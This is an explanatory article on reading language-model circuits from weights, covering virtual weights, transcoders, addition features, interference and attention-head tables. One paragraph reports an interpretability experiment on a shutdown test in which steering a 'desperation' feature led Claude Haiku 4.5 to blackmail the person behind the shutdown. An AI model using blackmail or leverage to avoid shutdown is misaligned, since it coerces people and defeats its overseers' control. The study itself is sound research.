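One feature was highly active on token 37 of an example whose text was hidden. Attribution led back to first-layer features on the same token, whose de-embeddings consisted of semicolon variants. A feature on the previous token had years such as 1973 and 1967 at the top of its de-embedding, and one on token 31 had an opening parenthesis. The strongest fixed connections into a feature on token 35 came from two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. The researchers guessed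 that the original feature responds to semicolons in citations. When they then looked at the text, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

In this case, the team learned which features mattered from the prompt and what those features meant from the fixed weights. Hiding the prompt's text concealed less than it may seem, because many first-layer features respond to a single token, so a list of the active ones nearly reveals the text. The team therefore repeated the exercise on other features without using any information about first-layer activity on the prompt.

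### Three routes from one feature to another

Ameisen and colleagues extended the virtual weight to cross-layer transcoders. A CLT feature writes a different vector to each later layer, so the formula adds up everything it writes before the target reads the stream:

V(s→t) = (Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_{s,ℓ}) · e_t

Here ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers of the source and the target. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −3) to the outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3. A target in layer 3 with the encoder vector (0.5, 1) receives the first two vectors, which sum to (3, 1), so the weight is 2.5. A target in layer 4 receives all three, which sum to (3, −2), so with the same encoder vector its weight is −0.5. The source therefore excites the target in layer 3 and inhibits the one in layer 4.

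This weight covers only one of the three routes by which a feature can influence another.

| Route | What happens | Strength on a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | The target reads what the source wrote to the same token's residual stream | Source activation × virtual weight |
| Attention-direct | One or more attention heads carry the source's output to the target | Source activation × attention weights × a fixed number for that path |
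| Indirect | The source affects other features, which affect the target | Depends on the activations and thresholds along the way |

Only the residual-direct route has a simple fixed weight. An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions. Indirect influence appears as a path of several edges. The meaning of "virtual weight" varies between papers. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, it includes the paths through attention, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

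The restriction is serious because the residual-direct route only connects features at the same token position. In the acronym graph, the edges from "Digital" to the features that promote a D at the end of the prompt all run through attention heads, so a list of virtual weights would include none of them.

The attention-direct route has a fixed part, the dot product without the attention weight, and it can be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated it for the sentence about a war's dates, the task that Goodfire also studied in GPT-2 Small. They examined one head in layer 9 that an earlier study had found important, and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most over 100 versions of the sentence. Some of the strongest fixed connections through this head came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the more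 than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. But the researchers already knew which head to examine, and the fixed part alone doesn't show when a head attends to the year.

### Adding 36 and 59

The most detailed comparison between a graph for one prompt and the weights behind it concerns addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it arrives at 95. Addition suits this comparison because the team could run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot each feature's activity on a 100 by 100 grid, which completely describes the feature's behaviour on these sums. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots or stripes.

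The graph shows several calculations in parallel. Some features represent the last digit of each number, others its exact value, and others its rough size. In one path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 feeds features for sums that end in 5. Two other paths estimate the size of the sum, one roughly and one more precisely, and activate features for sums near 92. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 indicate that the answer is 95.

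The team tested the graph with the same intervention as for the acronym. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. This looks like the right tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9, but the team warns against reading much into the number. Suppressing the features for 9 produced 91, but the same reasoning would give 92. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. These results are good evidence for separate paths, but the exact wrong answers remain unexplained.

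The feature for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" belongs to a group that the team calls lookup-table features, because each acts like one entry in an addition table. These features are necessary because a feature for sums ending in 5 can't work directly from the two last digits.

If one part of a feature's input depends on the first number a and another on the second number b, the total before the threshold is

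h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

for some functions u and v and a constant c. It follows that

h(36, 59) + h(27, 48) = h(36, 48) + h(27, 59)

because both sides contain the same terms. Both sums on the left end in 5, so a feature for sums ending in 5 must exceed its threshold on each. The left side is then more than twice the threshold, and so is the right side. At least one of the totals on the right must therefore exceed the threshold too, and the feature will respond to 36 + 48 = 84 or to 27 + 59 = 86. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

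A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Suppose it receives 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 1 if the second ends in 9, and has a threshold of 1.5. It is active only when both conditions hold. A later feature can then respond to every sum that ends in 5 by adding up the outputs of the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs. The argument applies to the model's own neurons as well as to transcoder features, as long as attention and normalisation are the same on all four prompts. It shows only that some intermediate step is necessary. The team observed in the CLT that this step takes the form of lookup-table features.

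### From one sum to ten thousand

A graph for 36 + 59 includes only the lookup features needed for that sum. To see the others, the team examined the virtual weights among all features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". They repeated the analysis on the 18-layer model, where 2,931 features were prominent on these problems.

Most connections made sense given the grids of the two features they link. Features that detect one of the numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum, which promote the answer. Features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, although 7 + 8 plays no part in 36 + 59. Some features also promote outputs directly, such as a rough-size feature that promotes all answers in its range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers,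 so the model seems to combine many partial rules instead of following one procedure.

This analysis goes beyond a single prompt, but it doesn't use weights alone. The weights come from the CLT, and the team chose which ones to examine using activations on 10,000 prompts. The result is a general account of one narrow domain, though the cut-off could hide exceptions within it, such as a feature that handles only nine particular sums. The weights also don't show how the two numbers reach the "=" token, where the features combine them, because attention heads carry them there.

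The grids were as important as the selection, because when the team labelled features from ordinary text examples, they thought a lookup feature for 6 + 9 responded to all sums ending in 5. In most domains nobody can plot a feature's behaviour on every input, so such a mistake would be hard to notice.

Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues mention one other success. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), virtual weights showed that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues mostly found global connections hard to understand, partly because of interference weights and partly because virtual weights omit attention.

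### Which features can be described from weights

If a researcher doesn't restrict the domain, the weights into a feature may still reveal what it responds to. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this idea in a method called WeightLens. It works through a model's transcoders from the first layer to the last, in three steps:

1. It compares a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding and keeps the tokens with exceptionally high scores, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
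2. It calculates the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations out, and adds the tokens that already describe these features.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards any token that doesn't activate the feature.

Because of the third step, WeightLens doesn't rely purely on weights, but it still needs no dataset and no second language model to write descriptions. The researchers added the step because many strong weights turned out to be meaningless. For instance, one of the strongest connections into a feature for insects that live on plants came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

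The weights into a feature for the word "all" in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B include both misleading and informative ones. The tokens with the strongest direct weights into the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and didn't activate it. But the feature also had an extremely strong virtual weight from a layer 18 feature whose top tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL".

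The researchers compared these weights with an attribution graph for "The team completed all". In that graph, the layer-20 feature received 8.91 from the embedding of "all" and 8.03 from the layer-18 feature. The layer-18 feature received 60.67 from the same embedding and at most 8.39 from anything else, so it responds directly to the word, and the layer-20 feature depends heavily on the layer-18 feature. An analyst who looked only at the layer-20 feature's direct connection to the vocabulary would have learned nothing useful about it. This is only one prompt, and the researchers don't claim that the link matters wherever "all" occurs.

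WeightLens produced a description that passed the third step for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of these features respond to particular words regardless of context. In Gemma and Llama, they are common in early layers, rare in the middle and somewhat more common towards the end. The other features seem harder to describe in general, since descriptions based on their activations also scored poorly.

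The researchers scored the descriptions on about 250 features per layer. "Clarity" measures whether a language model can use the description to write text that activates the feature. "Purity" measures whether the feature is active mainly on text that fits the description. For four layers of Gemma 2 2B, the table compares WeightLens with MaxAct*, which shows a language model the texts on which a feature is most active.

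| Layer | Clarity: WeightLens | Clarity: MaxAct* | Purity: WeightLens | Purity: MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

WeightLens does better on clarity and worse on purity. It finds words that activate a feature but misses other inputs that do. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to Python plotting code and to the word "receptor". WeightLens kept "receptor" but rejected "plots" and "plotted", even though a feature for those words has a strong weight to the layer-3 feature. The weight was correct, but the test was too narrow to confirm it, because those words don't activate the layer-3 feature without the surrounding code.

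Another score measures whether changing a feature alters the model's output in the way its description implies. It did not exceed 0.15 for any method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect by itself. The descriptions are much better evidence of what activates a feature than of how the feature affects the output.

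For features that depend on context, the same team developed CircuitLens, which analyzes individual inputs. For each text that activates a feature, it identifies the earlier tokens that contributed through attention heads and hides the rest. It then groups texts in which the same features and heads contributed, and a language model describes each group. It can also identify which of the model's next words depend on the feature. One feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and certain verbs, which explains little about its role. CircuitLens showed that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

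Fixed weights can partly make up for a lack of data in this method. When CircuitLens used texts from a sample of 24 million tokens, its descriptions of features in layer 23 had a clarity of 0.42. Adding the words from WeightLens raised this to 0.65, close to the 0.68 that CircuitLens reached with a sample about a hundred times larger. In layer 12, where few features respond to fixed words, adding them raised clarity only from 0.24 to 0.25.

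### Predicting which features steer behaviour

WeightLens mainly uses the connections into a feature, but the connections out of it may show what the feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether these outgoing connections predict the result of steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and watching how the model's output changes.

The researchers started with two features that seemed to represent green. Both were active on the same token of a prompt asking for the colour of grass, and both directly promoted words related to green. Yet suppressing the second feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the first had no effect. Their effects differed because the first feature connected downstream to features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colours on web pages, while the second connected to features for naming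 colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

For a broader test they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to be the right one, and varied the information it received. They also varied the order of the features, placing the right one in each position twice. The score is

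(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, and downstream features helped noticeably more than output tokens. The best score, 0.355, is still far from perfect, since it corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4 in a group of five. Ten groups are also a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

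To choose the downstream features, the researchers ranked connections by virtual weight multiplied by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on real text. They didn't test ranking by unadjusted weights or by joint activity alone, so the results don't show how much the weights contributed to the improvement.

The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to relate to desperation. Only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not.

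## Interference: large weights that do nothing useful

Virtual weights often connect unrelated features. The Anthropic team that developed cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) examined a feature in its 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The team also sampled 1,000 features from its study of addition and checked, over about 150 million tokens, whether the two features in each connected pair were ever active together. Often they were not, and this included a significant proportion of the pairs with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile. The result suggests that these weights do nothing, although the sample may have lacked the texts where they matter.

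The likely cause is superposition. If features share dimensions, some of the weights between them exist only because of the overlap.

### Why shared dimensions force unwanted weights

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and carries three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer only has to copy each feature, so it reads each one along the direction in which an earlier layer wrote it. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. The dot products give something else:

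| | Copy of 1 | Copy of 2 | Copy of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the unwanted weights don't affect the output. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the copies receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features are output at half their strength.

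Choosing other directions would not eliminate the interference. The table is the product of a matrix that compresses three features into two dimensions and a matrix that expands them again, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most 2. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has rank 3. If the diagonal entries are all one, the squares of the six unwanted weights must add up to at least 1.5, which is their sum in the 120-degree arrangement. A language model has many more features per dimension, with perhaps millions of features in a few thousand dimensions.

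The same thing happens to weights that perform a more interesting computation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah called it weight superposition. He imagined "ideal weights" W*ᵢⱼ between the features of one layer and those of the next. If the features have the directions uᵢ in the first layer and vⱼ in the second, the observed weight from feature k to feature l is

Σᵢⱼ W*ᵢⱼ (uᵢ · u_k)(vⱼ · v_l)

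Suppose the only nonzero ideal weight is a 1 from feature 1 in one layer to feature 1 in the next, and both layers use the 120-degree arrangement. The observed weight from feature 2 to feature 2 is then (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, although that connection serves no purpose. If the connection were useful, the extra 0.25 would help. Olah noted that weights can apparently reinforce each other in this way, whereas overlap between features always seems harmful.

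Olah and colleagues later doubted that an observed weight is simply the sum of ideal weights. Suppose a layer must double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The formula gives an observed weight of 2 + 2 = 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features. In such cases the observed weight is more like the maximum of the ideal weights than their sum. This is discouraging for attempts to recover ideal weights with compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing many sparse quantities from fewer measurements, because these techniques require linear compression.

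### Two definitions and a toy model

There are two ways to say which weights are interference. One compares each observed weight with its ideal value and calls the difference interference. The other asks what happens to the model's loss, its average prediction error, when someone sets the weight to zero:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with it

If ΔL is positive, the weight is real. If it is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

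Olah and colleagues stress that these definitions differ. Suppose a weight should be 1 but is 0.7 in the model. It contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition, but is entirely real by the second because the model does worse without it. The accidental 0.25 in the example above is also interference by the first definition, but real by the second if it happens to reduce the loss.

To study interference where they knew the right answer, the researchers trained a small network to reproduce 100 features after compressing them into 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared the weights from features to output tokens in two one-layer language models.

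If interference weights were always small, an analyst could simply ignore small weights. But in the 2023 work, the real and interference weights of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, overlapped in size. The researchers therefore built a second toy network, which had to compute

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

for 128 inputs and 128 outputs, again through a bottleneck, this time of 16 dimensions. The matrix A contains only about 200 real connections, whereas the trained network has 16,384 virtual weights. Real and interference weights now overlapped in size, as they had for base64. This shows that superposition can produce the overlap, but not how often it does. The researchers had to search for suitable settings, and they could not get the full pattern they wanted to persist when they trained the network to convergence.

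Neither definition is practical for a large model. A CLT with ten million features has up to 10¹⁴ pairs to test, and the researchers worry that a complete description might need billions of features.

It is also unclear whether analysts should discard interference weights. They are real connections in the trained network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The researchers think alignment work can probably ignore them, but are not fully convinced. The loss-based definition uses ΔL, an average over some body of text, so a circuit without interference weights describes how the model behaves on that kind of text and does not support claims about every possible input.

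### Weighting connections by what occurs together

A cheap way to reduce interference is to combine each virtual weight with statistics about when its two features are active. Dunefsky and colleagues computed what the CLT team later called expected residual attribution (ERA). For a virtual weight V from a source feature with activation a_s to a target feature with activation a_t, it is

ERA = E[1(a_t > 0) · a_s] · V

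Here E is the average over a large sample of tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average direct contribution to the target, counting only tokens on which the target is active. Because weakly active features are often hard to interpret, the CLT team also introduced a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. It is called TWERA, for target-weighted expected residual attribution:

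TWERA = (E[a_t · a_s] / E[a_t]) · V

As an invented example, suppose feature B is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 9 on five of them and 1 on the other five. Four earlier features connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight into B | When B is active, the source is | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never active | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | at 2 on the five strong tokens | 0.005 | 0.9 |
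| D | 0.5 | at 2 on the five weak tokens | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.05 | at 20 on all ten tokens | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Both scores eliminate A, which has by far the largest weight but never acts on B. Only TWERA distinguishes C from D. When the team sorted the connections of its game-name feature by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. A feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out.

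Feature F shows the drawback. It has the smallest weight of the four but the highest scores, because it is so active. The team also found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values in its model. Because the scores are averages over a particular collection of text, they reorder the remaining connections as well as removing interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of dataset. On legal documents, for example, F might rarely be active, and the ranking would change even though the weights stayed the same.

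### Connections that keep a feature silent

Inhibition is a more serious problem. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero for their connection, just as they are for two features that never interact.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress these "can't answer" features. This suppression lets the model answer a question about Michael Jordan, but the "can't answer" features are active when the question is about the invented Michael Batkin. The negative weights from the familiar-name features to the "can't answer" features are therefore needed to explain why the model answers the question about Jordan. But the "can't answer" features have zero activation on tokens where the suppression works,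 so the statistics reflect only any tokens where it fails.

Attribution graphs have a similar blind spot because they leave out inactive features. The researchers got around this by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This comparison works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

Inhibition also determines what the line-break feature detects in the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The line-break token's direct weight to the feature is only weakly positive, and in code, other whitespace tokens receive about as much input through attention as line breaks do. But those tokens have negative weights to the feature, so they would need much more input through attention to activate it.

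With invented numbers, let the feature's threshold be 5 and the input through attention 7. A line break adds 0.5, so the sum is 7.5 and the feature is active. A tab has a weight of −4, which brings the sum down to 3, and the feature stays off. Turner and colleagues detect such effects by recalculating the feature's activation as if the weight were absent:

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − s·w)

In this formula, f is the feature's activation, f_pre is the sum before the threshold, s is the source's activation and w is the weight. For the tab, f is 0 and f_pre − s·w is 3 + 4 = 7, which exceeds the threshold. So Δf is 0 − 7 = −7, meaning the weight suppresses an activation of 7. A method limited to active features would assign this weight no effect.

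### Learning which connections to keep

Another option is to train the transcoder so that most pairs of features are not connected. Olah and colleagues mention learning a mask over the virtual weights, similar to Drori's 2025 work on sparsely connected CLTs. These CLTs multiply each virtual weight by 0 or 1, and training adjusts these numbers together with the features. A penalty on the ones removes as many connections as possible. The mask is the same on every input. A negative weight can survive if it helps to reconstruct the model's activations, so the method does not exclude inhibition from the start.

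Drori tried this on Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers, and also trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs. The method still takes attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model. Reconstruction was more accurate when features had more connections. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many but not all of the features and connections Drori inspected were interpretable. Overall reconstruction was poor, partly because many features were never active. The same thing happened when Drori trained the dictionaries in the ordinary way, so sparse connections were probably not the main cause.

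These results don't settle whether the method is useful. Drori doubted that the connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder, and expected a clear advantage only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature. Reaching so few may be hard if the features are too specific. A later feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal might require separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. Memory is another obstacle, since the number of mask entries grows with the square of the number of features. A more drastic alternative, used in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), is to train the language model itself with mostly zero weights.

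Researchers can also learn which connections matter without changing the network. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second toy network of Olah and colleagues, but could reproduce its behaviour reliably only by keeping the compressing matrix fixed during training. They then gave every virtual weight an adjustable score. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, mostly switches off all but the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The final scores rank all the weights.

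This ranking was far better than ranking by ERA, TWERA, weight size or the frequency of joint activity. Removing the right number of weights lowered the network's loss, as one would expect if some weights were harmful. The test network has only 16,384 virtual weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would be computationally feasible for a CLT.

Arora and colleagues also criticise ΔL as a standard of truth because it is measured by removing one weight at a time. Suppose two sources are always active together and contribute +3 and −3 to the same output. Removing either weight alone changes the output by 3, so both can seem important, but removing both changes nothing. Testing weights in groups would reveal this, but there are far too many groups to test them all.

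### Measuring every weight's effect in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of interference in a trained language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of its matrices. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added the transcoder's error back in, and wrote out every connection separately. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens of the vocabulary and 1,024 positions.

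| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output logit | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to output logit, through four heads | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to feature, through four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that affect attention scores, in four heads | 104.9 million |

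The connections total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. They all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so they cannot vary independently.

The researchers' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter written in capitals in some paper titles. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. A badly trained transcoder can't explain the connection, because the input and output are ordinary tokens. The model still predicts "E" because other contributions outweigh the one from this weight.

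To judge weights systematically, the researchers gave each one two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each output logit, and Var_p(a) is the variance of those additions when each token counts according to its predicted probability p. The formula, which uses a quantity called Fisher information, approximates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the weight. The unit is the nat, the same unit as the loss. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, it simplifies to

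½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the source's activation. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the model never considers its target likely. Suppose a source is active, with s = 1, on one token in a hundred. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.00000005. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.0008, almost 18,000 times as much.

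Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, the same quantity as ΔL. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, the change on one token is

ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w (the last term only if j is the correct token)

With w = 1, s = 1 and p_j = 0.2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 if j is incorrect and raises it by 0.865 if j is correct. If these amounts were the same in every case, the weight would lower the average loss as long as j was correct more than 13.5 per cent of the time. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive and its target is never correct, so removing it always lowers the loss.

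Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average. The researchers estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation to estimate for weights that don't lead directly to logits, and for the model as a whole they estimated it from random samples, using a billion tokens.

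### What the scores reveal about large weights

Among the weights from "IN", the one to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals. Some large weights are helpful, though. One feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the East Asian full stop and pieces of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights to tokens such as "European". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

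A feature for word endings in French and other European languages is a harder case. Its largest weights point to Arabic script and are useless or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

Across the whole model, both helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. This is a problem for any method that relies only on unusually large weights, including Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens. WeightLens checks whether the words it finds activate the feature, so it can reject a meaningless large weight, but it cannot recover a small weight that it left out.

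Effectiveness works better at the extremes. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective ones had almost no influence on the loss, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. In between, effectiveness could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones. Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as rough substitutes for effectiveness, and found that effectiveness gave quite similar results to a modified version of ERA. They think such substitutes may still be useful for large models, where calculating effectiveness would take too much compute.

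### Why removing interference is not enough

The researchers next removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.070 nats |

These losses are small. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random from the vocabulary. Removing the smallest weights first, without regard to their effect, did much more damage. But removing 85 per cent of the weights still leaves about 17 times as many as the original model had parameters. When the researchers cut the weights to roughly the original model's parameter count, performance suffered badly.

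A better score might make it possible to remove more weights, so the researchers estimated how many are worth keeping. Of 7,765 randomly sampled weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, but many of these contribute almost nothing. Keeping the most helpful 2.4 per cent of all weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent.

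The 2.4 per cent figure is the most encouraging result in the study, but it still amounts to about eight million weights for a one-layer model, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. Finding them would require calculating the helpfulness of every weight. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which is what Arora and colleagues object to. Turner and colleagues also expect the effects to interact when many weights are removed together.

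They conclude that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, and suspect that no other way of scoring the same weights would do much better. They think a better basis is needed, meaning a better set of units between which to measure the weights. Suppose each of 100 word-ending tokens raises the probability of each of 200 word-starting tokens. Describing this token by token takes 20,000 weights, all of them helpful, so no filter should remove any. With one unit for "a word has just ended", the description takes 300 weights, 100 into the unit and 200 out of it.

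Nobody has yet found such a basis for this model. Turner and colleagues suggest that their scores could help to recognise one, because in a good basis the vast majority of weights would be useless or harmful, leaving a small, readable set. An analyst would still have to work out how the remaining paths combine and how the softmax divides attention among tokens.

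## Reading attention heads from their weights

Virtual weights leave out attention, which is the only way information moves between token positions. An attention head's matrices are fixed, like the model's other weights, so researchers have tried to read them directly, starting with models small enough to write out in full.

### Two matrices for each head

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head's four matrices act only in pairs. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, give the score with which position i attends to position j:

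score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

(Most models also divide it by a constant.) The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, combine in a similar way. If A is the attention pattern, the head adds this to position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

A head's fixed parts are its QK matrix, which determines where it attends, and its OV matrix, which determines what it copies. Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps in the computation.

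### Tables of tokens

The entries of these matrices mean nothing by themselves, because the individual dimensions of the stream have no meaning. But in a model with one layer of attention and no MLPs, a head reads only token embeddings, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. Leaving aside position and normalisation, Elhage and colleagues could therefore write the whole model as a sum of paths from input tokens to output logits:

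logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

Here W_E is the embedding, W_U is the unembedding, h runs over the heads, and tⱼ is a vector that selects the token at position j. The formula contains two kinds of table, and the attention scores depend on a third:

| Product | What an entry gives |
|---|---|
| W_U W_E | How much the current token directly raises a possible next token |
| W_U W_OV W_E | How much an attended token raises a possible next token |
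| W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | The score with which the current token attends to an earlier one |

Anyone with the weights can calculate these tables without running the model. The first table mostly holds facts about pairs of tokens, such as "Obama" following "Barack". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries.

Together, a head's two tables describe patterns called skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. In "keep … in mind", for example, the current token is "in". The QK table gives a high score to the earlier "keep", and the OV table shows that attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely. Most heads in these models mainly copy, which means they attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and make them more likely. Some can copy a word even when it is split into tokens differently. For example, "Ralph"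 is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely.

The tables also reveal mistakes. The QK table doesn't depend on the next token, and the OV table doesn't depend on the current one, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found such errors, which few people would think to test for with prompts.

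### A test for copying

A head's OV table has billions of entries, too many to read in full, so the team used its eigenvalues to measure whether the head copies. In a copying head, tokens should raise their own logits, which makes the diagonal of the table positive. If M is the table and Mv = λv for some combination of tokens v, then a positive λ means that the tokens in v (all plural words, for instance) raise their own logits as a group. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In one model, the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were positive enough to indicate substantial copying, which matched what the team saw when they inspected the tables.

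Positive eigenvalues are not proof, as an invented table for two tokens shows:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on logit of token 1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Effect on logit of token 2 | −1.5 | 3 |

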